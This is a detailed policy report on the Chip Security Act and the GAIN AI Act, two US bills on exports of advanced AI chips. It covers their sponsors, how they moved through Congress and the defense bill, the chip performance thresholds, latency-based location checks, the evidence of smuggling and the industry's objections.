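# The Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act: their sponsors in Congress, the arguments and the outcome

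## US controls on AI chip exports and the lawmakers behind the two bills

The Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act are two bills on the export of advanced AI chips, which are processors that train or run AI models and are powerful enough to fall under US export controls. Members of both parties introduced the bills in the US Congress in 2025. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check that an exported chip is where its exporter says it is. The GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) would give American buyers the chance to buy chips before a company could sell them to a "country of concern" such as China.

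As of December 5, 2026, neither bill is law, though the Chip Security Act is close. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let it and two other export-control bills be added to the annual defense bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico's report that Scott had not previously signaled support for the measures. The GAIN AI Act had its best chance a year earlier, when the Senate passed it as part of the previous defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final version.

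### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods with military uses. It lists these goods by code, and a product's code and destination determine whether a company needs an export license, which is government permission to ship that product to that country or buyer. BIS can grant the license, refuse it or attach conditions. It also sets the policy for reviewing applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it almost always refuses, while "case by case" review leaves the outcome open. BIS can switch between these policies without changing which chips are on the list, so a small rule change can open or close a market worth billions of dollars.

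The Biden administration put advanced chips under these controls in October 2022. Export control code 3A090 covers the chips themselves, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. Without the second code, a company could avoid the chip rule by shipping whole servers. The Chip Security Act as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it would apply to products under both codes, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

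Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mostly on its total processing performance, or TPP, a measure of computing power that BIS adopted in 2023:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, the step that a neural network repeats. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip is multiplying. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations in their advertised speeds. In practice, the result is therefore the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length.

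Nvidia rates its H100, a data-center chip from 2022, at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, not counting a shortcut that doubles the figure for some workloads. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or 15,824. (The chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is nearly the same.) The strictest band of 3A090 starts at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100 has more than three times that.

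A lower band starts at a TPP of 2,400. In that band, BIS also considers performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) to stop companies from replacing one large chip with several small, dense ones. Nvidia designed its H20, a reduced-power chip for the Chinese market, around these limits. The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the threshold. Its density, about 2.9, is also low enough to pass.

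TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic performance. The H20 moves data to and from its memory at about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. Memory speed is often the bottleneck when a finished model is generating answers for users, so the H20 could do well over 15% of the H100's work despite having only 15% of its TPP. People who wanted tighter controls could fairly argue that the H20 met the letter of the rules but not their purpose.

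### The policy in spring 2025

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued what became known as the diffusion rule. Earlier controls had concentrated on China and a few dozen other destinations. The diffusion rule extended the license requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies faced few limits, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred. Every other country got a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, and could receive more through data-center operators that had US approval.

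One reason for the quotas was diversion, in which a legally exported chip ends up with a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have it. Smugglers tend to route chips to China through third countries, and CSIS names the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong as key hubs. A quota on a third country limits how many chips can be diverted from it.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Cotton had introduced the Senate version of the Chip Security Act on May 8, and the House sponsors introduced theirs on May 15. The timing may be partly coincidental, but location checks are a natural substitute for quotas, because a government that can locate exported chips has less reason to limit their number. Cotton made a similar argument in *Cotton Introduces Bill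 to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025), saying that with better security the US could "continue to expand access to U.S. technology". The bill would also have the Commerce Department recommend ways to make export controls more flexible.

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell its H20 chip to China. It based the requirement on memory speed and the speed of connections between chips, since the H20's TPP was under the limit. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July the administration reversed itself and said it would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

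By autumn the debate had shifted to stronger chips. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi released the House version of the GAIN AI Act on October 30, hours after President Trump said he had discussed China's access to Nvidia processors with President Xi Jinping, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by House After Trump-Xi Talks* (2025). In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a successor to the H100 with the same arithmetic speed and better memory. The H200's TPP is more than six times the H20's. Faisal reports that as of December 4, 2026, the US was still allowing H200s into China case by case, while the newer Blackwell generation remained off limits.

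None of this required a vote in Congress. In April 2025 the administration blocked a chip that scored 2,368, and eight months later the president was ready to approve one that scored nearly 16,000. Lawmakers who objected could write letters and hold hearings, but they needed a statute to bind BIS.

### The sponsors

Each bill exists in two versions, one in each chamber; Congress calls the matching version a companion bill.

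| Bill | Introduced | Sponsors at introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, Senate (S. 1705) | May 8, 2025 | Tom Cotton (R) |
| Chip Security Act, House (H.R. 3447) | May 15, 2025 | Bill Huizenga (R) and Bill Foster (D), with John Moolenaar (R), Raja Krishnamoorthi (D), Rick Crawford (R), Darin LaHood (R), Ted Lieu (D), Josh Gottheimer (D) |
| GAIN AI Act, House (H.R. 5885) | October 30, 2025 | John Moolenaar (R) and Raja Krishnamoorthi (D) as leads |
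| GAIN AI Act, Senate (S. 3150) | November 6, 2025 | Jim Banks (R) and Elizabeth Warren (D), with Tom Cotton (R), Dave McCormick (R), Chuck Schumer (D), Chris Coons (D) |

Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee since January 2025. That post gives him access to classified reporting on smuggling and considerable credibility on China, but no control over export law, which the Banking Committee handles in the Senate. The Senate sent both bills to that committee, according to the official texts of U.S. Congress' *S. 1705* (2025) and U.S. Congress' *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025).

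According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, Warren, of Massachusetts, is that committee's ranking member, or senior Democrat, and Banks, an Indiana Republican, was also a member when the Senate voted on the GAIN AI Act. Neither could make the committee vote on a bill, because the chairman sets the agenda. For most of this period the chairman, Scott, had not backed either bill. But Cotton, Banks and Warren had another way to advance the bills, because in 2025 all three also sat on the Armed Services Committee, which drafts the Senate's defense bill.

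In the House, the Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls. Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, chairs its South and Central Asia Subcommittee, which despite its name also oversees BIS. Huizenga led a hearing on the bureau's budget in June 2025 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement*, 2025) and still chaired the subcommittee in July 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). Of all the sponsors, Huizenga has the most direct oversight of the agency that would have to carry out the bill.

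Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is a physicist who worked at the Fermilab particle accelerator before entering politics. He described himself as "Congress' chip designer, AI programmer, and PhD physicist" in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025). His expertise helps the bill because critics say that the technology will not work.

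In 2025, Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chaired the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, was its ranking member. The committee can investigate and publish but cannot send legislation to the House floor, so its leaders work by drawing attention to problems and recruiting colleagues. For instance, the committee raised the smuggling issue in its report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek shortly before the Chip Security Act appeared. Krishnamoorthi gave up the ranking post in January 2026 and Ro Khanna of California took over, as Northey (2026) reported in *Khanna becomes top Dem on minerals-focused China panel*. Krishnamoorthi was still a member of the committee in September 2026.

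Crawford became chairman of the House Intelligence Committee in January 2025, so the heads of both intelligence committees had signed on to the Chip Security Act within its first week. Schumer, who signed on to the GAIN AI Act, leads the Senate Democrats.

Cotton introduced the Senate Chip Security Act alone. By March 2026 BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, listed eight cosponsors: the Republicans Banks, Josh Hawley, Cynthia Lummis, McCormick and Pete Ricketts, and the Democrats Coons, Maggie Hassan and Brian Schatz. Warren is not on that list but has also signed on, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Joins Cotton on Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced AI Chips*. Five senators (Cotton, Warren, Banks, McCormick and Coons) back both bills, as do Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi in the House.

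The bills' sponsors were unusually evenly split by party. The House Chip Security Act began with four Republicans and four Democrats, and the Senate GAIN AI Act with three of each. Party is not a good guide to who opposed the bills either. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, urged Republican senators not to put the GAIN AI Act in the defense bill, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks ‘Very Suspicious’ Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*. The sponsors' hardest argument was with the administration, which most of the Republican sponsors otherwise supported.

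### Two ways to become law

A bill ordinarily goes first to a committee, which considers it, amends it and votes to send it to the full chamber. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it. Most bills never get out of committee. In the Senate, those that do compete for limited floor time and usually need 60 of 100 votes to end debate.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines that version. The Senate version was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracker page *Chip Security Act*, and the separate Senate GAIN AI Act was still in committee in September, according to PolicySoup's *GAIN AI Act of 2025*.

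The alternative is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), usually called the defense bill, which sets military policy and authorizes military spending. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Because members expect it to pass, they try to attach their own measures, including many only loosely connected to the armed forces. They can add a measure while the Armed Services Committees are writing their drafts, through an amendment on the floor, or during the final negotiation between the House and Senate.

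In September 2025, Banks and Warren filed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the 2026 defense bill, two months before they introduced it as a separate Senate bill. The Congressional Record (2025) notes that the amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", which here means only that it was on file for the Senate to take up later. In October, the Senate passed its defense bill with the GAIN AI Act included. The House version had no such provision, as Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* points out, so the act's survival depended on negotiations between the two chambers.

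In principle, the two chambers settle their differences in a conference committee, a temporary panel with members from both. In recent years, the leaders of the two Armed Services Committees have more often worked out a compromise informally. The negotiators can drop a provision that one chamber passed or add one that neither did. If a provision falls under another committee, they by custom ask that committee's leaders for consent, which is why a Banking Committee chairman has so much say over chip controls in a military bill. Each chamber then votes on the compromise as a whole, with little or no chance to amend it.

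The 2027 defense bill has followed a similar course. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three China-related export-control measures to the bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares with the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft.

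The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and loses its cosponsors and committee votes. The separate GAIN AI Act, still in committee at last report, has about four weeks left. The Chip Security Act faces the same deadline, but it is to be part of the defense bill, which negotiators may release within days.

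## The Chip Security Act: checking where exported chips are

The Chip Security Act that Congress may be about to pass is mostly weaker than the one its sponsors introduced in May 2025. They have doubled the main deadline, made some duties optional and given exporters ways to comply without changing the chip. They have also made the bill stricter in a few places. Negotiators had not released the text of the defense bill as of December 5, 2026, so an amendment that Huizenga drafted in June is the best guide to what it will contain.

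### How the text changed

The May 2025 House bill gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that implements location verification on every covered chip. The chip had to have the mechanism before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. A chip security mechanism could be hardware, software, firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) or a physical safeguard. The Senate bill defines the term in the same words. The House bill allowed any technique that was "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment.

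The bill would also require anyone with a license to export covered chips to tell BIS promptly if they learned, from credible information, that a chip was not at the location on the license application or had gone to a different user. They would also have to report any tampering or attempted tampering.

The Commerce Department then had a year to study further mechanisms, which had to include ways to check what kind of work a chip is doing and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the Secretary found a mechanism appropriate, the department had to require it within two years of finishing the study. Senator Tom Cotton's office said this slower schedule allows for the years companies need to develop a new generation of chips.

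The revisions began within weeks. U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, was an amendment to replace the bill's whole text. It offered audits and certifications as alternatives to signal-based checks and moved the reporting deadline from 180 days to a year. In August Huizenga drafted an amendment to that year's defense bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which allowed a year for location verification too.

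The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own substitute on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, while Bill Huizenga's office's *UNANIMOUS* gave the result as 42–0. The official list of actions on the bill, which a vote-tracking site reproduces, has "Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0", so the committee did record a vote. (House committees often take a voice vote first and a recorded one later in the day, which may explain the discrepancy.)

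Rehman quotes the main clauses of that substitute. Huizenga's June 28 amendment to the 2027 defense bill reuses much of their wording (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 substitute | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for checks | 180 days | One year | One year, following a report to Congress at 210 days and draft rules at 270 |
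| What Commerce must require | Location verification on each chip | A reliable way to tell whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, "to the extent consistent with" Commerce's own recommendations |
| Reports to BIS | Mandatory, on credible information of diversion or tampering | Mandatory, whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | The same trigger, but Commerce may leave the duty out |
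| Study of further mechanisms | Due in one year | Due in two years | Due in two years |
| Adopting those mechanisms | Commerce must, if it finds them appropriate | Commerce may | Commerce may |

The change between the March and June texts could matter a great deal. The March text made the Commerce Department require as much checking as was practicable. The June text made it require only what fits the recommendations in its own report, so the department could limit the checking it has to require by recommending little.

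The reporting duty became stricter and then optional. The 2025 bill required exporters to report only what they happened to learn. The March version made a failed check enough to require a report, after a reasonable time for repairs. That rule is better for catching smugglers, because they can keep a stolen chip disconnected so that the exporter learns nothing. The June amendment keeps this trigger but lets the Secretary decide whether to require reporting.

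The June amendment also has a narrower aim than the 2025 bill, which would have required a report if a chip licensed for Malaysia turned up in Indonesia. The amendment focuses on destinations of concern, meaning countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others the Secretary names. It covers only products for data centers and excludes ordinary processors and network switches. Its list of methods to study no longer mentions checking a chip's workload or modifying its functionality, although the Secretary can still study "any other method".

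The June amendment adds a waiver that wasn't in the 2025 bill. To use it, the Secretary must find that the checks unduly burden US competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers haven't dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips without such checks. The waiver would be hard to use casually, because Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

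In other respects the amendment is stronger than the original. The 2025 bill let the department demand information only from license holders, but the amendment extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip. It also treats any violation as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which carries civil and criminal penalties. Every version allows but does not require the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman argues that the record should be mandatory.

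Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, and Huizenga's office did credit "industry feedback" for improving the bill. The bill allows two years for the study and two more to act on it, so any improved mechanisms might not arrive until four years after enactment, and by then the chips will be several generations old.

The government's own costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version the committee approved would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That would pay for ten more BIS employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each. The estimate doesn't cover what chipmakers would pay. Exporters of these chips already need a license, so the budget office does not count new license conditions as a federal mandate on them.

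### Inspections, attestations and pings

The June amendment lists three kinds of check and allows the Secretary to accept others. The Secretary can also require different checks for different regions or companies, depending on the risk of diversion.

The simplest method is an inspection, in which someone visits the data center where the chips should be and counts them. This works even where the computers have no internet connection, as in some high-security facilities. The weakness, as Rehman points out, is the word "periodic" in the bill. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. The bill does not prevent the Commerce Department from requiring surprise inspections, but does not oblige it to.

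With an attestation, a company vouches for the chips. The company must be based in the United States, be a subsidiary of one that is, or be approved by the Secretary as reliable. A US company or subsidiary must also certify that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. Attestation suits an American cloud provider running its own data center abroad, which can account for its chips at little extra cost. It's less suitable for chips that a distributor sells to a little-known company.

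The third kind of check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal, or "ping". A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and the response time. Each chip has its own key, which cannot be extracted, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* (GeoComply sells location checks). A valid signature therefore shows that a real chip answered, not software imitating one. GPS would not work because its signals are too weak to reach inside data centers and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

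Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. In a round trip of *t* milliseconds a signal can cover at most 200*t* km, half of it on the way out, so:

maximum distance = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* km

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur, where the chip is also meant to be. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so a round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 10, the chip is not in Shenzhen. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, which can cause a false alarm by making a chip look farther away than it is, but can't make it look closer.

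One server may not be enough near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would need a reply from the chip in under 2 milliseconds to rule out China by itself. Adding servers in other directions narrows the area where the chip could be. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, describes a system with a dozen or more servers and a median accuracy of about 60 miles. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but half of the estimates would be less accurate than that, so a data center near the Chinese border would need servers close by.

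The network would not be expensive by the industry's standards. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank cited by Transformer, estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that the network would need 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The upper figure is more than the budget office expects BIS to spend on the whole bill through 2031, so someone else would presumably have to pay for the servers. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used Google's existing cloud servers, which suggests the network could be run for less.

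Location checks show where a chip is, but not who is using it. They would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia over the internet. A missing response doesn't prove much either, since the chip might be in China, in storage or broken. Someone would have to find out which, and the ten new employees at BIS would also have other duties.

### The evidence of smuggling

The sponsors argue that chips are getting past the existing export controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes Moolenaar saying that China is "actively working to break the law and smuggle American chips". Huizenga described the bill in milder terms, as "scaling up best security practices and encouraging innovative technologies". Cotton spoke of "safeguarding America's technological edge". Huizenga and Moolenaar both cited the Trump administration's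 July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", which was hard to believe even then. Transformer lists a New York Times report of vendors openly selling H100s at a Shenzhen market and a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reaching China in three months. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time. Usually a shell company imports the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

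The criminal cases of March 2026 gave the bill its momentum. A week before the committee voted, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a large American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Huizenga's office cited charges that same week against three people for smuggling "billions of dollars" of advanced chips, apparently the same case. On March 25, the day before the vote, the Justice Department announced charges against two Americans and a Chinese national over a plan to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million, according to Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. (That would be about $283,000 a chip, which is closer to the price of a server with eight of them.)

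These are allegations, and they don't show how much smuggling goes undetected. In one of the cases, according to the Washington Examiner, the defendants set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. If the Commerce Department relies on inspections alone, it will be using a method that these defendants were allegedly prepared for. Dummy servers might fool an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels, but a ping would expose them because they have no key to sign with.

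The value of location checks also depends on which chips the United States allows China to buy. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the checks make sense only if the government "cares about restricting China's chip access". Chinese companies don't need to smuggle chips they can buy legally, but they have a reason to keep trying to smuggle Blackwell chips, which are still off limits.

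### The industry's objections

In 2025, Nvidia summed up its public case against building controls into chips as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, and a kill switch is a way to disable it remotely. Nvidia was responding to Chinese authorities, who had questioned the security of its chips, and it had sales to protect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes the slogan to rebut it. Transformer replies that a timing check needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch and that the bill does not require them.

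That is right about location verification, but Nvidia had some reason to worry about the rest of the 2025 bill. Its study of ways to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips could well have led to a kill switch, which the Commerce Department would have had to require if the Secretary found it appropriate. Before introducing the bill, Foster told Reuters that he also planned a similar measure, which would stop unlicensed chips from booting up (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). The June amendment largely meets this objection by stating that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip working outside a set area) or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. This is not quite a ban, because the Secretary may still be free to require these measures.

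The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a different argument, that a mechanism added for the government's benefit can give attackers a way in. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip from the 1990s with a built-in way for US authorities to listen to calls. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in it, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Clipper was designed to give access to conversations, while a ping reveals "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip", as an expert put it in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Still, any new firmware that communicates with an outside server can have bugs, and a bug in this firmware would be in many data centers at once. The June amendment does not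 direct the Secretary to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but someone would still have to test whether a given mechanism does.

Chipmakers also fear losing customers to Huawei if foreign buyers see American chips as surveillance devices, and CSIS has similarly warned of damage to trust in US technology. In a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders, six companies argued the opposite, that stronger checks would bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. A mandate would create a market for companies that sell tracking, so their praise for it should carry less weight than a chipmaker's. Cotton had made much the same argument as the six companies in 2025, but the bill guarantees only recommendations, not looser controls.

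The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), dated March 3. The objection about testing is fair, because a demonstration on a few H100s is not the same as checking chips in thousands of data centers, some of whose owners may be trying to cheat. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls the demand for proof at global scale a catch-22, because nobody can test the system at that scale without deploying it. It also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Inspections and attestations now count as chip security mechanisms, so exporters could comply without any on-chip mechanism if the Commerce Department allows it.

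Foster says Nvidia went further in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when the bill's technical safeguards came up, the company's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This account rests solely on the word of Foster, who is a sponsor of the bill. He said Nvidia's people "never put anything in writing", and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. He also said he had not asked why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. His next proposal, a bill in the new year, is tougher and closer to his original idea. It would require a license to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect.

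Nvidia's own software makes Foster's account easier to believe. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and can show which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. In late November 2026, while the defense bill was under negotiation, Nvidia made the software a requirement for some foreign customers. On November 30 it announced wider export-control and national-security programs (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

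Nvidia's requirement that customers run software that can locate chips makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. But the software, Fleet Intelligence, was built for customers who want to know where their chips are, whereas smugglers want to hide where theirs are. Because the requirement is company policy, Nvidia also decides which customers it covers and what to do when one of them stops reporting. The bill would give those decisions to the Commerce Department.

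## The GAIN AI Act: American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act would apply when a company asks for an export license, whereas the Chip Security Act deals with where chips go after export. To sell an advanced AI chip to a country of concern, the company would have to certify that American buyers had a right of first refusal and that the sale would not leave American orders unfilled. It would also have to certify that foreign buyers were not getting better prices or terms. The bill would require BIS to reject any application without the certification, but would not require it to approve one that had it.

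### Chips and destinations

The Senate bill of November 2025 covers chips and computers under export codes 3A090 and 4A090, close equivalents, and any other chip that meets one of these tests:

- a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 3.2 or more
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, bandwidth between chips of 1,100, or 1,700 for the two together

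The H20 falls below the limits in the first three tests, but the last test covers it because its memory bandwidth is nearly three times the bill's limit.

The Senate bill exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers. The September 2025 amendment had no such exemption, so it might have covered a gaming card like Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has a memory bandwidth of about 1,790 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's complaint that the bill would affect "any industry that uses mainstream computing chips" therefore had some merit when applied to the earlier text.

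The sponsors made their biggest changes to the list of destinations. Banks and Warren's amendment, printed in the Congressional Record, came first. Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, added a buyer-priority rule to his own package of changes on September 4, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) and Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describe the text in the defense bill.

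| Version | Destinations that trigger the certification | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Banks–Warren amendment, September 2025 | Countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, and countries that host or intend to host an embargoed country's military or intelligence facility | Public notice gives price and quantity |
| Senate defense bill, passed October 9, 2025 | The same two groups | Adds a certification about foreign competition |
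| House bill, late October 2025 | Arms-embargoed and terrorism-related country groups, Hong Kong and Macau, plus companies based there, wherever they operate | 15 days' notice; data-center chips only |
| Senate bill, November 2025 | The same as the House bill | 15 business days' notice; price and customer can stay confidential |

The wording about military facilities could have covered many countries. Djibouti has a Chinese naval base. American officials suspected in 2021 that China was building a military site in the United Arab Emirates, where US companies now want to put large data centers. The Director of National Intelligence would have decided which countries qualified, and could have included those that intended to host such a facility.

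Two weeks after the Senate vote, Banks rewrote the measure to focus on arms-embargoed countries. "We've made it stronger in a lot of ways," he told Bloomberg Government (*Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill*, 2025). The new list was shorter, with about two dozen countries by Brookings' count. But the September amendment's requirements depended only on where a chip was going, while the November bill's also depend on who owns the buyer. A Chinese company's data center in Malaysia would need the certification under the November bill, but probably not under the September amendment.

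The early amendment also required a license for exports to most of the world, except for three groups of mostly friendly countries. The later bills require one only for countries of concern and companies based there. They also drop some existing license requirements for "trusted" American companies that keep control of their chips abroad. To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, pass yearly audits or attest to its compliance, and have no more than 10% of its ownership in countries of concern. An American cloud provider would thus have needed a license to send chips to the Emirates under the September version, but could have built there without these licenses under the November version.

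The later bills also leave out the certification about foreign competition. It would have required exporters to affirm that foreign buyers wouldn't use the chips to compete with Americans outside the buyers' home market, according to *"America First" for AI Chips*, a note by the law firm Baker Botts. It's hard to see how Nvidia could have known that about a customer like Alibaba, which sells cloud services in many countries.

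### One order for China

Suppose the Senate bill is law and a cloud company in Shanghai orders 10,000 H200s. Nvidia would first have to publish a notice offering the chips to American buyers. The notice wouldn't have to include the customer's name, the price or the delivery schedule. Those buyers would then have at least 15 business days, or three weeks, to ask for some or all of the chips.

Say a startup in Texas asks for 2,000. Nvidia has to give it preference if it takes "material steps" to complete the purchase within another 15 business days. If several American companies want the same chips, Nvidia chooses among them, because the bill does not let the government do so. If the startup is not serious, Nvidia can export the chips under conditions BIS would set, but it may have lost six weeks.

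That leaves 8,000 chips for Shanghai. Nvidia now has to certify that it has no backlog of American orders for the H200 or for a comparable chip that shares much of its production process or supply. An order counts toward the backlog if it's documented, specifies quantity, price and delivery time, and can't be filled within standard lead times. One such order could block the whole shipment, even if it was for a different chip. The right of first refusal only reduces the shipment by the number of chips that Americans buy.

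Nvidia must also certify that it can't reasonably foresee the sale causing a backlog, or cutting critical production capacity for American buyers, over the next 12 months, and that it isn't offering foreign buyers better terms. BIS can consider whether to grant the license only after Nvidia has made all the required certifications.

Under the House bill, the notice period is 15 days rather than 15 business days, and American buyers must accept the terms on offer. The September amendment set no deadline for completing a purchase, so an American company could have held up a sale by asking for chips it never meant to buy.

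### The supporters

The September amendment opened with findings that demand for AI chips "far exceeds the supply" and that Americans wait "many months, if not longer" while manufacturers use production capacity on chips for China and its partners. It also stated that BIS should deny licenses for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and restrict weaker chips for as long as Americans were waiting for them. This statement of policy had no legal force, but it shows that the sponsors originally saw buyer priority as a rule for second-tier chips. The standalone bills that followed dropped the statement. They give American buyers priority for more powerful chips too if a president wants to sell those to China, but they don't call for denying the sale itself.

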